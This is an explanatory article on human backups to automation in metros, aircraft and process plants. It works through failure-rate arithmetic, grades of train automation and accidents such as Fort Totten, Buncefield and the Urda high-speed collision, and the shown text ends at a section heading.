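# Human oversight as a fail-safe in automated trains, aircraft and factories

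## What does it mean for a person to be the fail-safe?

A human backup is a person whose job is to notice and respond when an automated system fails, or to take over when the automation stops. Some metros run without a driver but keep staff in a control centre. Airliners fly on autopilot for most of a trip with two pilots in their seats, and refineries run under automatic control while a few operators watch the screens. These people stay because nobody expects the computers to cope with everything. Safety engineers sometimes assign a probability to the person catching a failure and use it to calculate whether a plant is safe enough to run.

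That number can be badly wrong. How much a person adds to safety depends on what has failed, how long they have to react, and whether the system can stay in a safe state in the meantime.

### Fail-safe, safe state and barrier

In everyday speech a fail-safe is any last line of defence. Engineers use the word more narrowly, for a design or arrangement that brings a system to a harmless condition, called the safe state, when something in it fails. American railway law defines this state strictly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *49 CFR part 236 subpart I PTC Systems*, which covers automatic braking systems for trains, defines it as one that cannot cause death, injury, occupational illness or damage to equipment when the system fails.

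Railway signalling provides a clear example of a fail-safe. Under the closed-circuit principle (*Principle, closed circuit* (1968)), current flows through a circuit when everything is working. If a wire breaks or the power fails, the loss of current puts the signal or brake into its most restrictive condition, without anyone having to notice the fault.

Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, collected definitions of "fail-safe" from cars, computing, nuclear power and spaceflight and found that they overlap and sometimes contradict one another. In their survey, Kopetz, who writes on real-time computing, holds that a safe state is a condition of the thing under control, not of the computer controlling it. For example, a flight computer can shut itself down correctly and leave the aircraft unable to stay in the air. They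 also include the International Atomic Energy Agency's point that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure. A signal that turns red when a wire breaks may still show green if somebody has wired it wrongly.

Stolte and colleagues use "fail-safe" only for systems that stop performing their function and enter a safe state. They call a system fail-operational if it keeps working at full performance despite a fault, and fail-degraded if it keeps working at reduced performance.

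A barrier is any technical or human measure that can by itself stop a failure from becoming an accident. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), in a presentation on how process plants count their layers of protection, summed up a complete layer as "detect – think – do". An alarm only detects, so it is not a barrier unless somebody hears it, understands it and can reach a valve that will close in time. A person who can see the problem but cannot act on it is not a barrier either.

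### Where each system can go when it fails

A train can usually stop, and once it has, it endangers almost nobody as long as the trains around it are held back. The equipment can apply the brakes without human help. Stopping is wrong in some cases, such as a fire in a tunnel, but it is the right default often enough that railways have built their whole protection around it.

A railway's fail-safe design can stop a train exactly as intended and still leave people responsible for its safety a few minutes later. The stopped train has passengers on board and blocks the line, so somebody eventually has to move it, perhaps with the equipment that stopped it still out of order. The train then runs in degraded mode, which means that operation continues under substitute procedures after a normal safety system is lost. These procedures consist largely of people talking to one another and observing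 speed limits that no machine enforces. A collision at Urda in Spain followed the loss of an automatic train protection system, which brakes a train if it exceeds its permitted speed or distance.

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight when something fails. Someone or something must keep flying it until it reaches a runway, which may be hours away, so "fail-safe" has a different meaning in aviation. Under *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a fail-safe design is one that makes catastrophic failures extremely improbable, usually through a combination of techniques. The list in *AC 25.1309-1* includes flight crew procedures alongside backup systems, separation of components and failure warnings, which makes the pilots part of the fail-safe design. The circular's replacement, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), implements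 an instruction from Congress that manufacturers clearly document certain failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

Process plants fall in between. *Control systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes passive from active protective actions. Passive actions, such as isolating the plant or cutting the power, let it settle down without further help. Active ones keep the plant safe only while something keeps working, such as emergency cooling or the injection of a chemical that slows a reaction. A reactor that makes its own heat goes on making it after the pumps stop. Active measures also depend on electricity, water and compressed air, which the fault that caused the shutdown may have cut off. Telling an operator to shut down may therefore be terrible advice for a chemical reactor, even though it is good advice for a conveyor belt.

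US rules for automated ships allow for this variety by requiring an evaluation for each subsystem, system or vessel, rather than setting one safe state for all of them. Under the heading *Failsafe* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the evaluation must find the failed condition with the least critical consequence, though that consequence may still be bad.

The role of a human backup depends on whether cutting the power is enough to make the system safe. If it is, the machine can protect people on its own, and the human's main safety task is the recovery. If the system has to keep running, a person may have to help prevent an accident as soon as something goes wrong.

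### Four jobs under one name

"Human oversight" covers at least four kinds of work, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

Operating means doing the task in normal running, such as driving the train, hand-flying a take-off or setting the flow into a tank. An operator is as likely to need a backup as to act as one. Train protection exists largely to catch drivers' mistakes, and HSE describes interlocks on process plants as devices that prevent hazardous actions by the operator as well as by the control system.

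Monitoring means watching automation that seems to be working, in case it is not. The person gets no prompt and has to suspect a problem from the instruments or the view outside, even though nothing has gone wrong for a long time. Experiments show that people monitor poorly when the automation is reliable.

Taking over is different because the automation signals its own failure. It disconnects or sounds an alarm, and the person has to understand the situation and control it, perhaps within seconds. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars under test, separates the two cases in safety drivers' records. Some disengagements happen because the car detects a fault or danger and hands back control, and others because the driver steps in when the car has detected nothing. The records leave out the occasions when both car and driver missed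 a danger and avoided harm by luck, so the paper rejects the disengagement rate as a measure of safety.

The last job is authorising exceptions. For example, a controller permits a train to pass a signal that is stuck at red, or a shift supervisor approves running a pump with a sensor bypassed because it keeps tripping the pump. Remote assistance, in which a distant person advises or authorises an automated vehicle without steering it continuously, is also this kind of job. The system has typically already reached a safe state, and the person's decision takes it out of that state. A mistaken authorisation can therefore start an accident, whereas a monitor's mistake fails to stop one that was already developing.

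An airline pilot may do three of these jobs in a single flight, while a metro controller may spend months monitoring and then have to authorise exceptions for an hour during a serious disruption.

### The accident-rate formula

For monitoring and taking over, the basic arithmetic is short:

accident rate = rate of automation failure × probability that the human backup fails, given that failure

If the automatic control of a tank fails dangerously once in ten years, and the operator misses or mhandles one in ten of those failures, there will be an accident once in a hundred years on average. HSE gives one in ten as the typical figure for an operator in a well-designed system. It accepts that one in a hundred may be achievable where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, which would reduce the rate to one accident in a thousand years. Engineers call the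 operator's figure a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a barrier does not work when it is needed, and they use the same measure for valves and relays.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, derive a version that includes the size of the loss:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here F is a failure of the system, H is harm, A is the level of automation and S is severity. The proof assumes that harm occurs only after a failure, and that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails. The first assumption leaves out every accident that a person starts while the automation is working correctly, by a needless intervention or a wrong authorisation. A full account needs a separate term for these accidents, and adding a human can increase that term while reducing the term for harm after a failure.

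The second factor implicitly includes time, because a backup that works too late counts as a failure. Srivastava and Sah use the case of Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose new software reactivated old code on 1 August 2012. Staff noticed and stopped it, but only after 45 minutes and $440 million in losses.

The factor is also conditional, because it describes how people perform when the automation has failed, which may differ from how they perform on an ordinary day. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spots 80% of the hazards in a laboratory and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If their misses are unrelated, 6% of the hazards (20% × 30%) get past both. If the assistant misses everything the researcher misses, that figure rises to 20% and the assistant adds nothing. If they never miss the same hazard, it falls to zero. Their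 individual scores are the same in all three cases, so testing the human and the machine separately cannot show which case applies.

In practice, the automation and the operator tend to fail on the same cases. One reason is that engineers eliminate the easy failures first. Suppose a hypothetical system has ten failures a year. Nine are obvious, and the operator mishandles 1% of them; the tenth is obscure, and the operator mishandles half of those. That makes 0.59 accidents a year. If engineers eliminate the nine obvious failures, automation failures drop by 90%, but accidents drop by only 15%, to 0.5 a year. The operator's overall chance of failing when needed rises from about 6% to 50%, though the operator has not changed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* makes the general point that a backup's chance of success depends on which failures the automation leaves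 to it, and that this mix changes whenever the automation does.

The operator probably does change, though. The same paper predicts that better automation will leave supervisors with a weaker grasp of the situation and less ready to believe they need to step in. Improving the first factor in the formula can thus worsen the second, so multiplying the new automation's reliability by human reliability measured with the old automation will give too optimistic a result.

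The remaining reason is that a single fault can disable both the automatic system and the human backup, as happened before the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot north of London. On the night of 10 December 2005, a six-million-litre tank was filling with petrol. According to *Buncefield*, the account of the causes by the British regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority, the automatic gauge stuck at 03:05, and the control-room display stopped changing while the petrol kept rising. Staff usually relied on alarms to manage filling, but all three alarms took their readings from the stuck gauge, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should have shut the valves, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its lever in the working position. Petrol began spilling from the roof at 05:37.

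The supervisor and the alarms relied on the same gauge, so when it stuck, both safeguards failed. Multiplying the chance of a stuck gauge by the chance of an inattentive supervisor would have underestimated the risk, because it treats the two as independent. Passers-by and tanker drivers, who could see the white vapour, raised the alarm. Employees then pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. It injured more than 40 people.

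Backups with no human in them can have the same problem. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) cites the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones because they were too similar. The best argument for a human backup is that a person is about as unlike a computer as a backup can be. This argument holds only if the person has a source of information that the computer does not depend on. The Health and Safety Laboratory doubted that such independence could be proved for plant operators in particular, because the same operator often runs the process and responds when it goes wrong.

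### Levels of automation

Descriptions of how humans and computers divide work usually go back to a ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. At the lowest level, the human does the whole job. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and waits for approval. At the highest level, it decides and acts alone. Railways have their own scale, the grades of automation from 0 to 4.

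A single scale of automation does not show which part of the job the computer does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages, each of which can be more or less automated: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At Buncefield, people still largely chose what to do, but that did not help once the automated acquisition of information had failed.

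These schemes are good for description, but it is less clear that they predict how well people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning reviewed the 18 experiments behind an influential 2014 meta-analysis of levels of automation and found that most had people do several tasks at once in a laboratory. They consider this a poor basis for conclusions about control rooms and other complex workplaces.

The scales also leave out how engineers built the automation. Nearly all train protection, autopilots and plant shutdown systems are conventional, meaning that people wrote down what the system must do, designed it to do that, and can check the design against the requirements. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training data, and has no comparable chain from requirement to design that anyone can check. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* concludes that this makes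 the first factor in the formula, the failure rate, harder to estimate than for conventional software. Part of the paper's answer is to put a simple conventional safety system behind the learned one, so that the human is not the only barrier left when the learned system fails.

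## What do staff still do on driverless metros, and how safe are the lines?

Metros have gone further than airlines in taking people away from the controls, partly because stopping is usually safe on a railway. Staff on driverless lines work in the control room, around the stations and on the equipment. Serious accidents on these lines seem to be rare, but automatic driving is not the only reason. Most of the lines are also fairly new and have doors along the platform edge, which would protect passengers even if a person were driving.

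### Who does what at each grade

The table sets out the railways' grades of automation (GoA), following the 2018 *World Report on Metro Automation* from UITP, the international association of public transport operators. The bottom grade comes from UITP's *Automated metros*, which compares it to a tram driven by sight in street traffic.

| Grade | Starts and drives the train | Stops the train | Closes the doors | Handles disruptions and emergencies |
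|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver, by sight | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA1 | Driver, within ATP limits | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | ATO | ATO | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | ATO | ATO | Attendant on board | Attendant on board |
| GoA4 | ATO | ATO | Automatic | Automatic |

ATP stands for automatic train protection. Automatic train operation (ATO) does the driving between stations, under the limits that ATP enforces.

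The driver's work changes most between GoA1, where the driver operates the train with a machine as backup, and GoA2, where the driver mostly watches a machine drive. People do this kind of monitoring badly. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), a study of main-line railways, predicts that Swedish drivers who make this change will face more boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. In a Dutch simulation for the same project, traffic controllers' workload rose because the information from ATO did not fit the software and procedures they already used.

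The word "automatic" in the bottom right-hand corner of the table overstates what software can do. Software can hold trains back or change the service, but it cannot lead passengers out of a tunnel. A control centre also monitors GoA4 trains remotely, according to *Helping you navigate the city easily with automated metros* by RATP Group, which runs the Paris metro.

### How a GoA4 train gets to the next station

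Most GoA4 lines use communications-based train control, in which trains and trackside computers exchange data by radio. UITP found it on 72% of the fully automated length in 2018. A trip between two stations goes roughly like this:

1. The train works out its own position and radios it to a computer responsible for that zone of the line.
2. The zone computer combines the positions of all its trains with data from the interlocking, the equipment that sets and locks the points. It then sends each train a movement authority limit, which is the place the train must not pass. Slides by RATP (2016) show this exchange running continuously in both directions.
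3. The ATP on board calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop before that limit. If the train goes faster, ATP applies the brakes.
4. ATO accelerates the train, keeps it below the ATP ceiling and brakes it to a stop at a mark on the platform.
5. The train doors and platform doors open together. The train cannot leave until both sets have closed and locked.

Safety depends mainly on the first three steps and on the door locks. ATP should intervene if ATO drives too fast, but it may not react if ATO stops a few metres too far along the platform, because the track there is clear.

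Many older lines detect trains with track circuits instead of radio. *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Fort Totten accident, explains the method. A transmitter sends a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end of a section. When a train enters, its wheels divert the signal away from the receiver, and the section registers as occupied. A broken wire also stops the signal, so the circuit should fail safely by showing the section as occupied.

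All of this uses conventional engineered software and electronics. Machine learning is only now being introduced, for instance to detect obstacles. None of the five steps involves looking at the track. ATP has data only on trains and points, so it can't detect a person or a fallen tree on the rails. GoA4 lines therefore try to keep people and objects off the track. According to UITP, 77% of stations on automated lines had platform doors in 2018. The main alternative is equipment that detects intrusions onto the track.

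Verification can show that a computer calculates correctly from its inputs, but a wrong input will still produce a wrong movement limit. The manufacturer Alstom is therefore too confident when it claims, in *Who drives the driverless train?*, that verification of the computers' calculations and messages "ensures that there are no accidents!"

### The people who remain

Control-room staff manage the service, speak to passengers over the intercom and organise the recovery when a train stops. They are a poor last defence against a collision. In Washington, the NTSB found that controllers' screens were not designed to give enough information, or to give it early enough, to warn of an imminent crash. The controllers relied on automatic train protection (ATP) to keep trains apart, and their screens used the same track circuits as ATP.

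The second group moves around the line. Nuremberg retrained drivers as station staff who advise passengers and go quickly to an automated train in trouble, according to *Automation Myth #1*, an article on railway automation. The line's safety depends partly on how quickly they arrive. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, published in June 2026 by RATP Dev, the RATP Group's international subsidiary, warns that with no staff on board, incidents can escalate faster if passengers feel unattended. It recommends fast detection, field teams that can mobilise quickly, and communications that keep working when other systems fail. The warning is more believable because RATP Dev has an interest in selling automated metros.

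Maintainers are the third group, and their mistakes probably matter most for collisions. A technician who leaves a detection circuit faulty endangers every train that crosses it, while a driver who misjudges a signal endangers one or two, and a GoA4 line has nobody in a cab to notice the fault. Some of the checking is now automatic. Tianjin's Line 8, which opened in November 2026, monitors its own equipment and gives early warning of faults.

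In *Hidden roles of the train driver*, Karvonen and colleagues (2011) asked what Helsinki would lose if its planned move to full automation removed metro drivers. Their three connected studies used core-task analysis, which identifies what a job must achieve and then what people do to achieve it. An earlier paper from the project, *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work*, drew on interviews, field observation and a workshop. Besides driving and working the doors, drivers anticipated, interpreted and reacted to events around the train. They also passed information between parts of the metro organisation. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that full automation could harm service and raise safety issues if the designers failed to provide for these tasks.

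The study establishes that the tasks exist, but it does not measure how many accidents they prevent. Helsinki later abandoned the project, so the city never tested the warning. Designers can still use the findings as a checklist. Platform doors replace the driver's watch over the platform edge. If a driver would have noticed a strange noise under the floor, a GoA4 line needs a sensor that can detect it or a passenger who reports it by intercom.

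### How many lines run this way

Published totals for the length of GoA4 lines differ mostly because they describe different years. UITP counted 1,026 km at the end of 2018 and more than 1,350 km two years later. A study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger, summarised in Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*, found 1,686 km in 2023, or 9% of the world's metro length. RATP Dev's 2026 study gives more than 2,300 km, including about 1,000 km in China.

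The Chinese part of that total is well out of date. China had 1,925 km of line running at GoA4 on 30 June 2026, according to China Association of Metros figures cited in the Xinhua report *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁* (毛 and 包, 2026). Replacing RATP Dev's 1,000 km with this figure brings the world total to about 3,300 km. The estimate is rough because it mixes dates and definitions. UITP leaves out systems whose trains hold fewer than 100 passengers, while the Chinese association counts urban rail more broadly. Even so, the world is probably already close to the 3,400 km that UITP and Roland Berger expected by 2030.

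Driverless operation has become normal for new lines. Of the rapid transit lines that opened in 2025 on fully separated tracks, 73% were automated, according to *No Need to Wait*, in which the New York advocacy group Effective Transit Alliance argues for an automated line.

### Four accidents, and the seconds available

Two of the four best-known accidents involving metro automation happened with a driver in the cab. The other two happened on driverless lines.

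On 22 June 2009, a train under automatic train operation (ATO) hit the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten in Washington at about 79 km/h. The crash killed nine people, including the driver of the moving train. The NTSB traced it to a track circuit that had missed almost every train in the five days since a crew replaced one of its components. The circuit was designed to be fail-safe if it lost its signal, but electronic noise from the transmitter was leaking through the equipment racks into the receiver, which treated it as the normal signal for an empty track.

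The following train had stopped correctly behind the other. After 17 seconds the control system stopped detecting the train in front and commanded the one behind to go at 55 mph (89 km/h). To the driver this would have looked like the usual restart after a queue. Because the track curved, she could have seen part of the train ahead from about 360 metres and all of it only from 143 metres, less than six seconds away at full speed. She did press the emergency button, but the NTSB calculated that even emergency braking from 143 metres would have led to a collision at 39 km/h, and braking three seconds later to one at 71 km/h.

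The NTSB concluded that she did not have enough time to stop once the whole train was in view. Its braking figures imply a stopping distance of about 180 metres, so she could in principle have stopped if she had braked within about seven seconds of first glimpsing part of the train. But she would have had to decide from that glimpse, around a curve, that the train was not moving and that a normally reliable system had failed. The control room was also poorly placed to notice the failure, because it received about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week and the display cleared many of them without anyone having to respond.

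Drivers had prevented collisions after the same kind of fault four years earlier. In June 2005, near Rosslyn station, a track circuit failed to detect a stationary train, and the driver behind noticed that ATO was not slowing his own train. He stopped about 15 metres short. His train was now in the faulty section and the circuit failed to detect it as well, so the next driver also had to intervene, stopping about 6 metres away. The first driver reported a problem with his speed commands. An engineer learned of the danger an hour and a half later, because he overheard someone mention the emergency braking.

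Washington's engineers then devised a better test for such circuits. It would have exposed the fault that later caused the Fort Totten crash, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after that crash knew about it. The two drivers at Rosslyn had given the organisation four years' warning, a kind of protection that the accident-rate formula leaves out.

On 15 November 2017, two trains collided at Joo Koon station in Singapore while the East West Line was changing to a new signalling system, with drivers still on board. The new software kept a protective zone around each train, but a fault removed the zone around one train as it passed an old trackside circuit. A second train stopped about 11 metres behind it at the station, then moved off automatically and hit it at about 16 km/h, injuring more than 30 people. At steady acceleration, the second train would have taken about five seconds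 to reach the first. Allowing for braking, its driver had perhaps three seconds to realise that the train should not be moving, and, as at Fort Totten, the dangerous movement began just like a normal one.

On 1 June 2019, a driverless train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line set off backwards at the Shin-Sugita terminus and hit the buffers about 25 metres away, injuring more than a dozen people. Investigators found that a wire had broken in the circuit that set the motors' direction, which left the motors in their previous direction. The protection system had no check for a train reversing out of a station. Under the closed-circuit principle, a broken wire should have kept the train still.

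The impact speed was about 25 km/h, which suggests that the train ran for about seven seconds. A driver would have had roughly five seconds to brake. Of the four cases, this one best supports having somebody in the cab, because a train going the wrong way is hard to mistake for normal service. But engineers could also remove the fault, and the operator resumed driverless running that summer after modifying the trains.

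On 10 May 2023 in Taichung, Taiwan, the boom of a construction crane fell across the elevated track beside a station while a driverless train was standing at the platform. The train then left and ran into the boom. One passenger died, and at least ten people were injured. Every train was where the signalling system had placed it, so nothing triggered automatic train protection (ATP). The rest of the station stop and a few seconds of running left well under a minute to react. That would have been too short for a report to go through a control room, but a driver looking out of the front window could have kept the train at the platform, and someone within reach of a stop button might have been able to as well.

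The chance that a person could prevent a crash thus depended on how obvious the danger was, as well as on how many seconds they had. At Fort Totten and Joo Koon, the driver had to distrust a movement that looked routine. In Yokohama and Taichung, the danger would have been plain to anyone at the front of the train, but nobody was driving. Removing drivers is therefore most dangerous in events that designers have not foreseen but a person would recognise at once. Keeping drivers also brings risks. In 2021, two trains collided on Kuala Lumpur's driverless Kelana Jaya line while a person was driving one of them by hand.

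### Washington switches ATO back on

After the Fort Totten collision, Washington turned off automatic train operation (ATO) and switched to manual driving. This was an odd remedy, since the fault lay in train detection, which protects manual and automatic trains alike. Randy Clarke, who runs the transit authority WMATA, made this point in Fortune's *'The transit world is where innovation goes to die'* (2026). ATO returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024, to the Green and Yellow Lines on 23 May 2025 and to the rest of the system on 15 June 2025. The drivers stayed on board, so the lines moved from GoA1 to GoA2. Because the tunnels and platforms also stayed the same, this is a cleaner comparison of manual and automatic driving than most.

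WMATA's main safety argument for automatic train operation (ATO) was that it would stop trains from passing red signals. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025), a paper for its board, reported no such incidents on the Red Line under ATO by April 2025, compared with three on the manually driven lines. This difference is weak evidence that ATO helped, because the Red Line made only about a sixth of the system's station stops. At the manual lines' rate, it would have had about 0.6 incidents in that time, so zero was the most likely result even if ATO had no effect.

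WMSC's *Red Signal Overruns* (2025), from the independent Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, tested the argument on more cases. Trains and maintenance vehicles had passed 42 red signals since January 2021. Of these overruns, 23 involved maintenance vehicles or happened in rail yards, where ATO does not work. Another 13 happened on the main line when ATO would not have been driving, such as during a signal failure. ATO could have prevented the remaining six, or one in seven of all the overruns.

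In one of the 2024 cases, a driver and a controller failed to compensate for a fault in the automation. Technicians had set up test equipment wrongly near King Street station, and a train received a command to go past a red signal at 55 mph. The driver reported passing the signal, and the controller cleared the train to continue to the station. The driver went on without checking how the points were set, and the train damaged them.

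The yearly number of red signals passed has not clearly fallen since ATO came back. WMSC counted 9 in 2023 and 14 in 2024. WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun at Brentwood Rail Yard* (2026) reports 11 in 2025 and 9 in the first five months of 2026. According to WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun Dulles Rail Yard* (2026), 7 of the 11 and 3 of the 9 happened in yards. That leaves 4 elsewhere in 2025 and 6 in the first five months of 2026, when ATO was available on every line. These numbers are too small to prove that anything got worse, and they do not show how many of the trains were in ATO. They are consistent with WMSC's finding that most of the risk lies in work that ATO never does.

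Station overruns, in which a train stops too far along the platform, went up sharply. WMATA's board paper gives the numbers for the first 16 weeks:

| Period | Manual driving, system-wide | Red Line under ATO |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December – 15 January | 24 | 84 |
| 16 January – 15 February | 24 | 69 |
| 16 February – 15 March | 25 | 46 |
| 16 March – 5 April | 17 | 13 |

The raw counts make ATO look better than it was, because manual trains made about five times as many stops. Based on WMATA's stop totals, ATO overran about once in 2,300 stops in the first month and once in 9,700 in the last three weeks. Drivers overran about once in 40,000 throughout. Even after improving, ATO overran about four times as often as drivers did.

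WMATA traced 46 of the overruns to a local problem at Judiciary Square station, where trains of one series falsely detected a trackside marker. But *Automatic Train Operations Update*, a WMATA presentation (Sundaram, 2025), reports that when ATO reached the Green and Yellow Lines, trains there overran 28 times in nine days. That rate, about once in 2,600 stops, was nearly as high as in the Red Line's first month.

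WMATA and its regulator, WMSC, disagreed about how much the overruns mattered. WMATA replied that automatic train protection was unaffected and that, as far as it knew, no comparable agency treated overruns as safety events. But both agencies it chose for comparison have platforms longer than their trains, which weakens that defence. Washington often runs eight-car trains into eight-car stations, so an overrun leaves part of the train beyond the platform. *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system*, published in Trains, reports that WMSC had counted 217 overruns by April 2025, about 38% of them by three cars or more. WMSC refused to let automatic train operation expand until WMATA met several conditions, including extra protection for people working on the track just past the stopping mark.

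WMSC backed down within weeks, but at the end of 2025 its *7K Railcar Software 6.2 Observation Run Inspection* (2025) still found more overruns under automatic operation than under manual driving and named railcar software as a contributing factor. WMATA is now pursuing full automation of the Red Line, which would leave no driver on board to deal with a train that stopped in the wrong place.

### Are driverless lines safer than lines with drivers?

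A fair safety comparison between grades of automation would need accident rates for each grade, per train-kilometre or per passenger, on otherwise similar lines. UITP's 2018 report lists less human error and better passenger protection among the benefits of full automation but gives no accident rates. RATP Dev credits the safety of automated metros to continuous speed control and platform protection together. That safety is hard to attribute to driverless operation itself, because GoA1 and GoA2 lines also have ATP to control their speed, and any line can install platform doors.

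A simple comparison of deaths per passenger between GoA4 lines and lines with drivers is severely confounded. GoA4 lines have platform doors at 77% of their stations, and these stop people from falling or jumping in front of a train, whether or not it has a driver. Lives saved by the doors would be wrongly attributed to the software. GoA4 lines are also young. The first opened in the early 1980s, and most of the total length dates from the past ten years, so their equipment is newer and their designers could plan the stations and tunnels around automation.

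Conversions of existing lines should make a better test because the tunnels stay the same, but they are scarce. UITP expected them to account for less than 7% of the growth in GoA4 length in the decade after 2018. Many conversion projects also add platform doors. RATP Dev describes a gradual approach in which a city installs the doors first and raises the grade of automation later. If a line ran for several years with both doors and drivers before going driverless, researchers could separate the effect of the doors from that of driverless operation. Serious metro accidents are so rare, though, that they would have to pool data from many such lines.

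## What happens when train protection fails and people take over?

Platform doors and new equipment are little help once a railway loses its automatic train protection (ATP). The trains stop, as designed, and staff must then restart them without it. On 28 October 2026, ATP failed on the high-speed line from Madrid to Seville, and a controller in Madrid told a train to restart at normal speed. Twenty-two minutes after the failure, that train hit the back of a stationary one near Urda, in the province of Toledo, and 69 people died.

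The sequence of events is much clearer than the reasons for it. Bustos (2026) reports in *One month since the Urda tragedy* that AITAT, Spain's transport accident investigator, has ruled out no hypothesis and expects to publish its final report within a year.

### What LZB does and what replaces it

The line's normal protection is LZB, a German-designed system that uses conventional equipment and no machine learning. A cable between the rails continuously exchanges data with the trains. The system tracks each train's position, sets how far and how fast it may go, and can brake it automatically to prevent a collision.

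When LZB fails, the line falls back on lineside block working, known in Spain as BSL. Signals beside the track divide the line into sections and should let a train proceed only when the section ahead is empty. A simpler protection system, ASFA, sends information to the train at certain points, mainly at signals, and can brake a train that passes a red signal. *Iryo pide revisar los protocolos de seguridad ferroviaria tras el accidente* (Costoya, 2026) gives 200 km/h as the limit for normal running in this mode.

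The switchover is most dangerous in the first few minutes. LZB follows trains continuously, so it can safely let several share one signal section. If it fails, two trains may be standing in the same section with no signal between them. The train behind has already passed the signal at the start of the section, so that signal can't protect the train in front, and ASFA has nothing to react to until the next signal.

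Until the section is clear, people have to keep those trains apart. The control centre and the drivers exchange *telefonemas*, which *AITAT details Urda accident in first report* (Bustos, 2026) describes as written messages sent remotely. A message can permit a train to restart, but it cannot brake the train if the permission was a mistake.

The rules covered this situation. According to Bustos, everything suggests that the two trains at Urda had stopped in the same section, in which case the second should have run at restricted speed. The equipment did not enforce this rule, so somebody had to recognise that it applied.

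### Twenty-two minutes at Urda

The train in front was Iryo 6076, run by a private operator, with 147 passengers and five crew. The train behind it was AVE 2080, run by the state operator Renfe, with 379 passengers and seven crew. Both were going from Madrid to Seville. The failure affected six trains along 63 km of line.

The times and speeds below come from AITAT's first note and a preliminary reconstruction in *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026). Positions are distances along the line.

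| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:31 | LZB fails |
| 08:36 | The control centre authorises AVE 2080 to restart |
| About 08:39 | AVE 02061, coming the other way, stops at km 125.2 |
| 08:43 | First clear sign that AVE 2080 is moving |
| About 08:47 | AVE 2080 is averaging 214 km/h |
| 08:51 | AVE 2080 passes near km 111 at a calculated 236 km/h |
| About 08:52 | AVE 02061 sets off slowly towards Madrid |
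| 08:53 | AVE 2080 hits Iryo 6076 at km 118.8 |

AITAT estimates an impact speed of between 160 and 200 km/h. The calculated speeds of 214 and 236 km/h are above the limit Costoya gives, but data from the train's recorder may correct them. In the reconstruction, the train slows to 181 km/h in the next interval, so it may already have been braking.

The Iryo was standing at the entry signal for Urda station, about 25 km ahead of where the AVE had stopped. According to ABC News' *Spain’s latest deadly train crash puts human error and systemic failure* (2026), its driver had tried to restart but told the controller that she could not override the automatic stop.

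People had far more time here than in the metro accidents at Fort Totten and Joo Koon, where drivers had only seconds. The control centre had 17 minutes to withdraw the authorisation, and the AVE apparently did not move for about the first seven. At some point the control centre learned that the Iryo was stuck. AITAT has collected the recordings and the message log, which should show when that report arrived, who heard it and whether that person knew the AVE was on its way.

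The AVE's driver had much less chance of preventing the collision alone. With steady braking of 1 metre per second per second, and even if the driver reacts instantly, a train needs about 1.5 km to stop from 200 km/h, compared with about 60 metres from 40 km/h. The driver would have had to see the other train from about 1.5 km away and realise that it was standing still on the same track.

A third train shows how much speed mattered. AVE 02061 was 6.4 km from the crash site when it set off, about a minute before the collision. At normal speed it could have arrived within a few minutes, possibly to find wreckage on its track. But it averaged only between 34 and 73 km/h and stopped about two kilometres short. A derailed train had already hit one coming the other way on the same line, at Adamuz in January 2026, killing 46 people.

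### The driver who refused

The control centre gave a wrong instruction to a fourth train that morning, as well as to AVE 2080. Sáiz-Pardo reports that investigators confirmed it had told the fourth train's driver to proceed at normal speed, and that the driver had refused. According to El Español's *La Agencia de Seguridad Ferroviaria alertó de fallos de comunicación* (2026), the driver warned that running could not be "normal", and the control centre agreed.

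The same procedure therefore led to both a human failure and a human rescue on the same morning. The rescue took only a short conversation, and it worked because the driver knew enough to question the order and staff at the control centre listened. An automated system that acted on every valid-looking authorisation would not have questioned the order.

One driver caught a wrong instruction and the other did not, but two cases are too few to estimate how often drivers catch them. The AVE's driver was not necessarily careless, since the controller is supposed to know where all the trains are and a driver can't see a train standing 25 km ahead. According to González (2026) in *Double failure revealed in Toledo train disaster*, Renfe maintains that its train followed its instructions. To compare the two drivers fairly, investigators would need to establish what each had been told about other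 trains and whether the rules required them to ask.

A single wrong instruction could be one person's momentary lapse, but a second on the same morning makes a shared cause more likely, such as a misunderstood rule, a misleading display or a controller with too much to do. A fifth train, a regional high-speed Avant, was also moving through the area, although the protocols required all traffic there to halt.

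### The minister's account and the unions'

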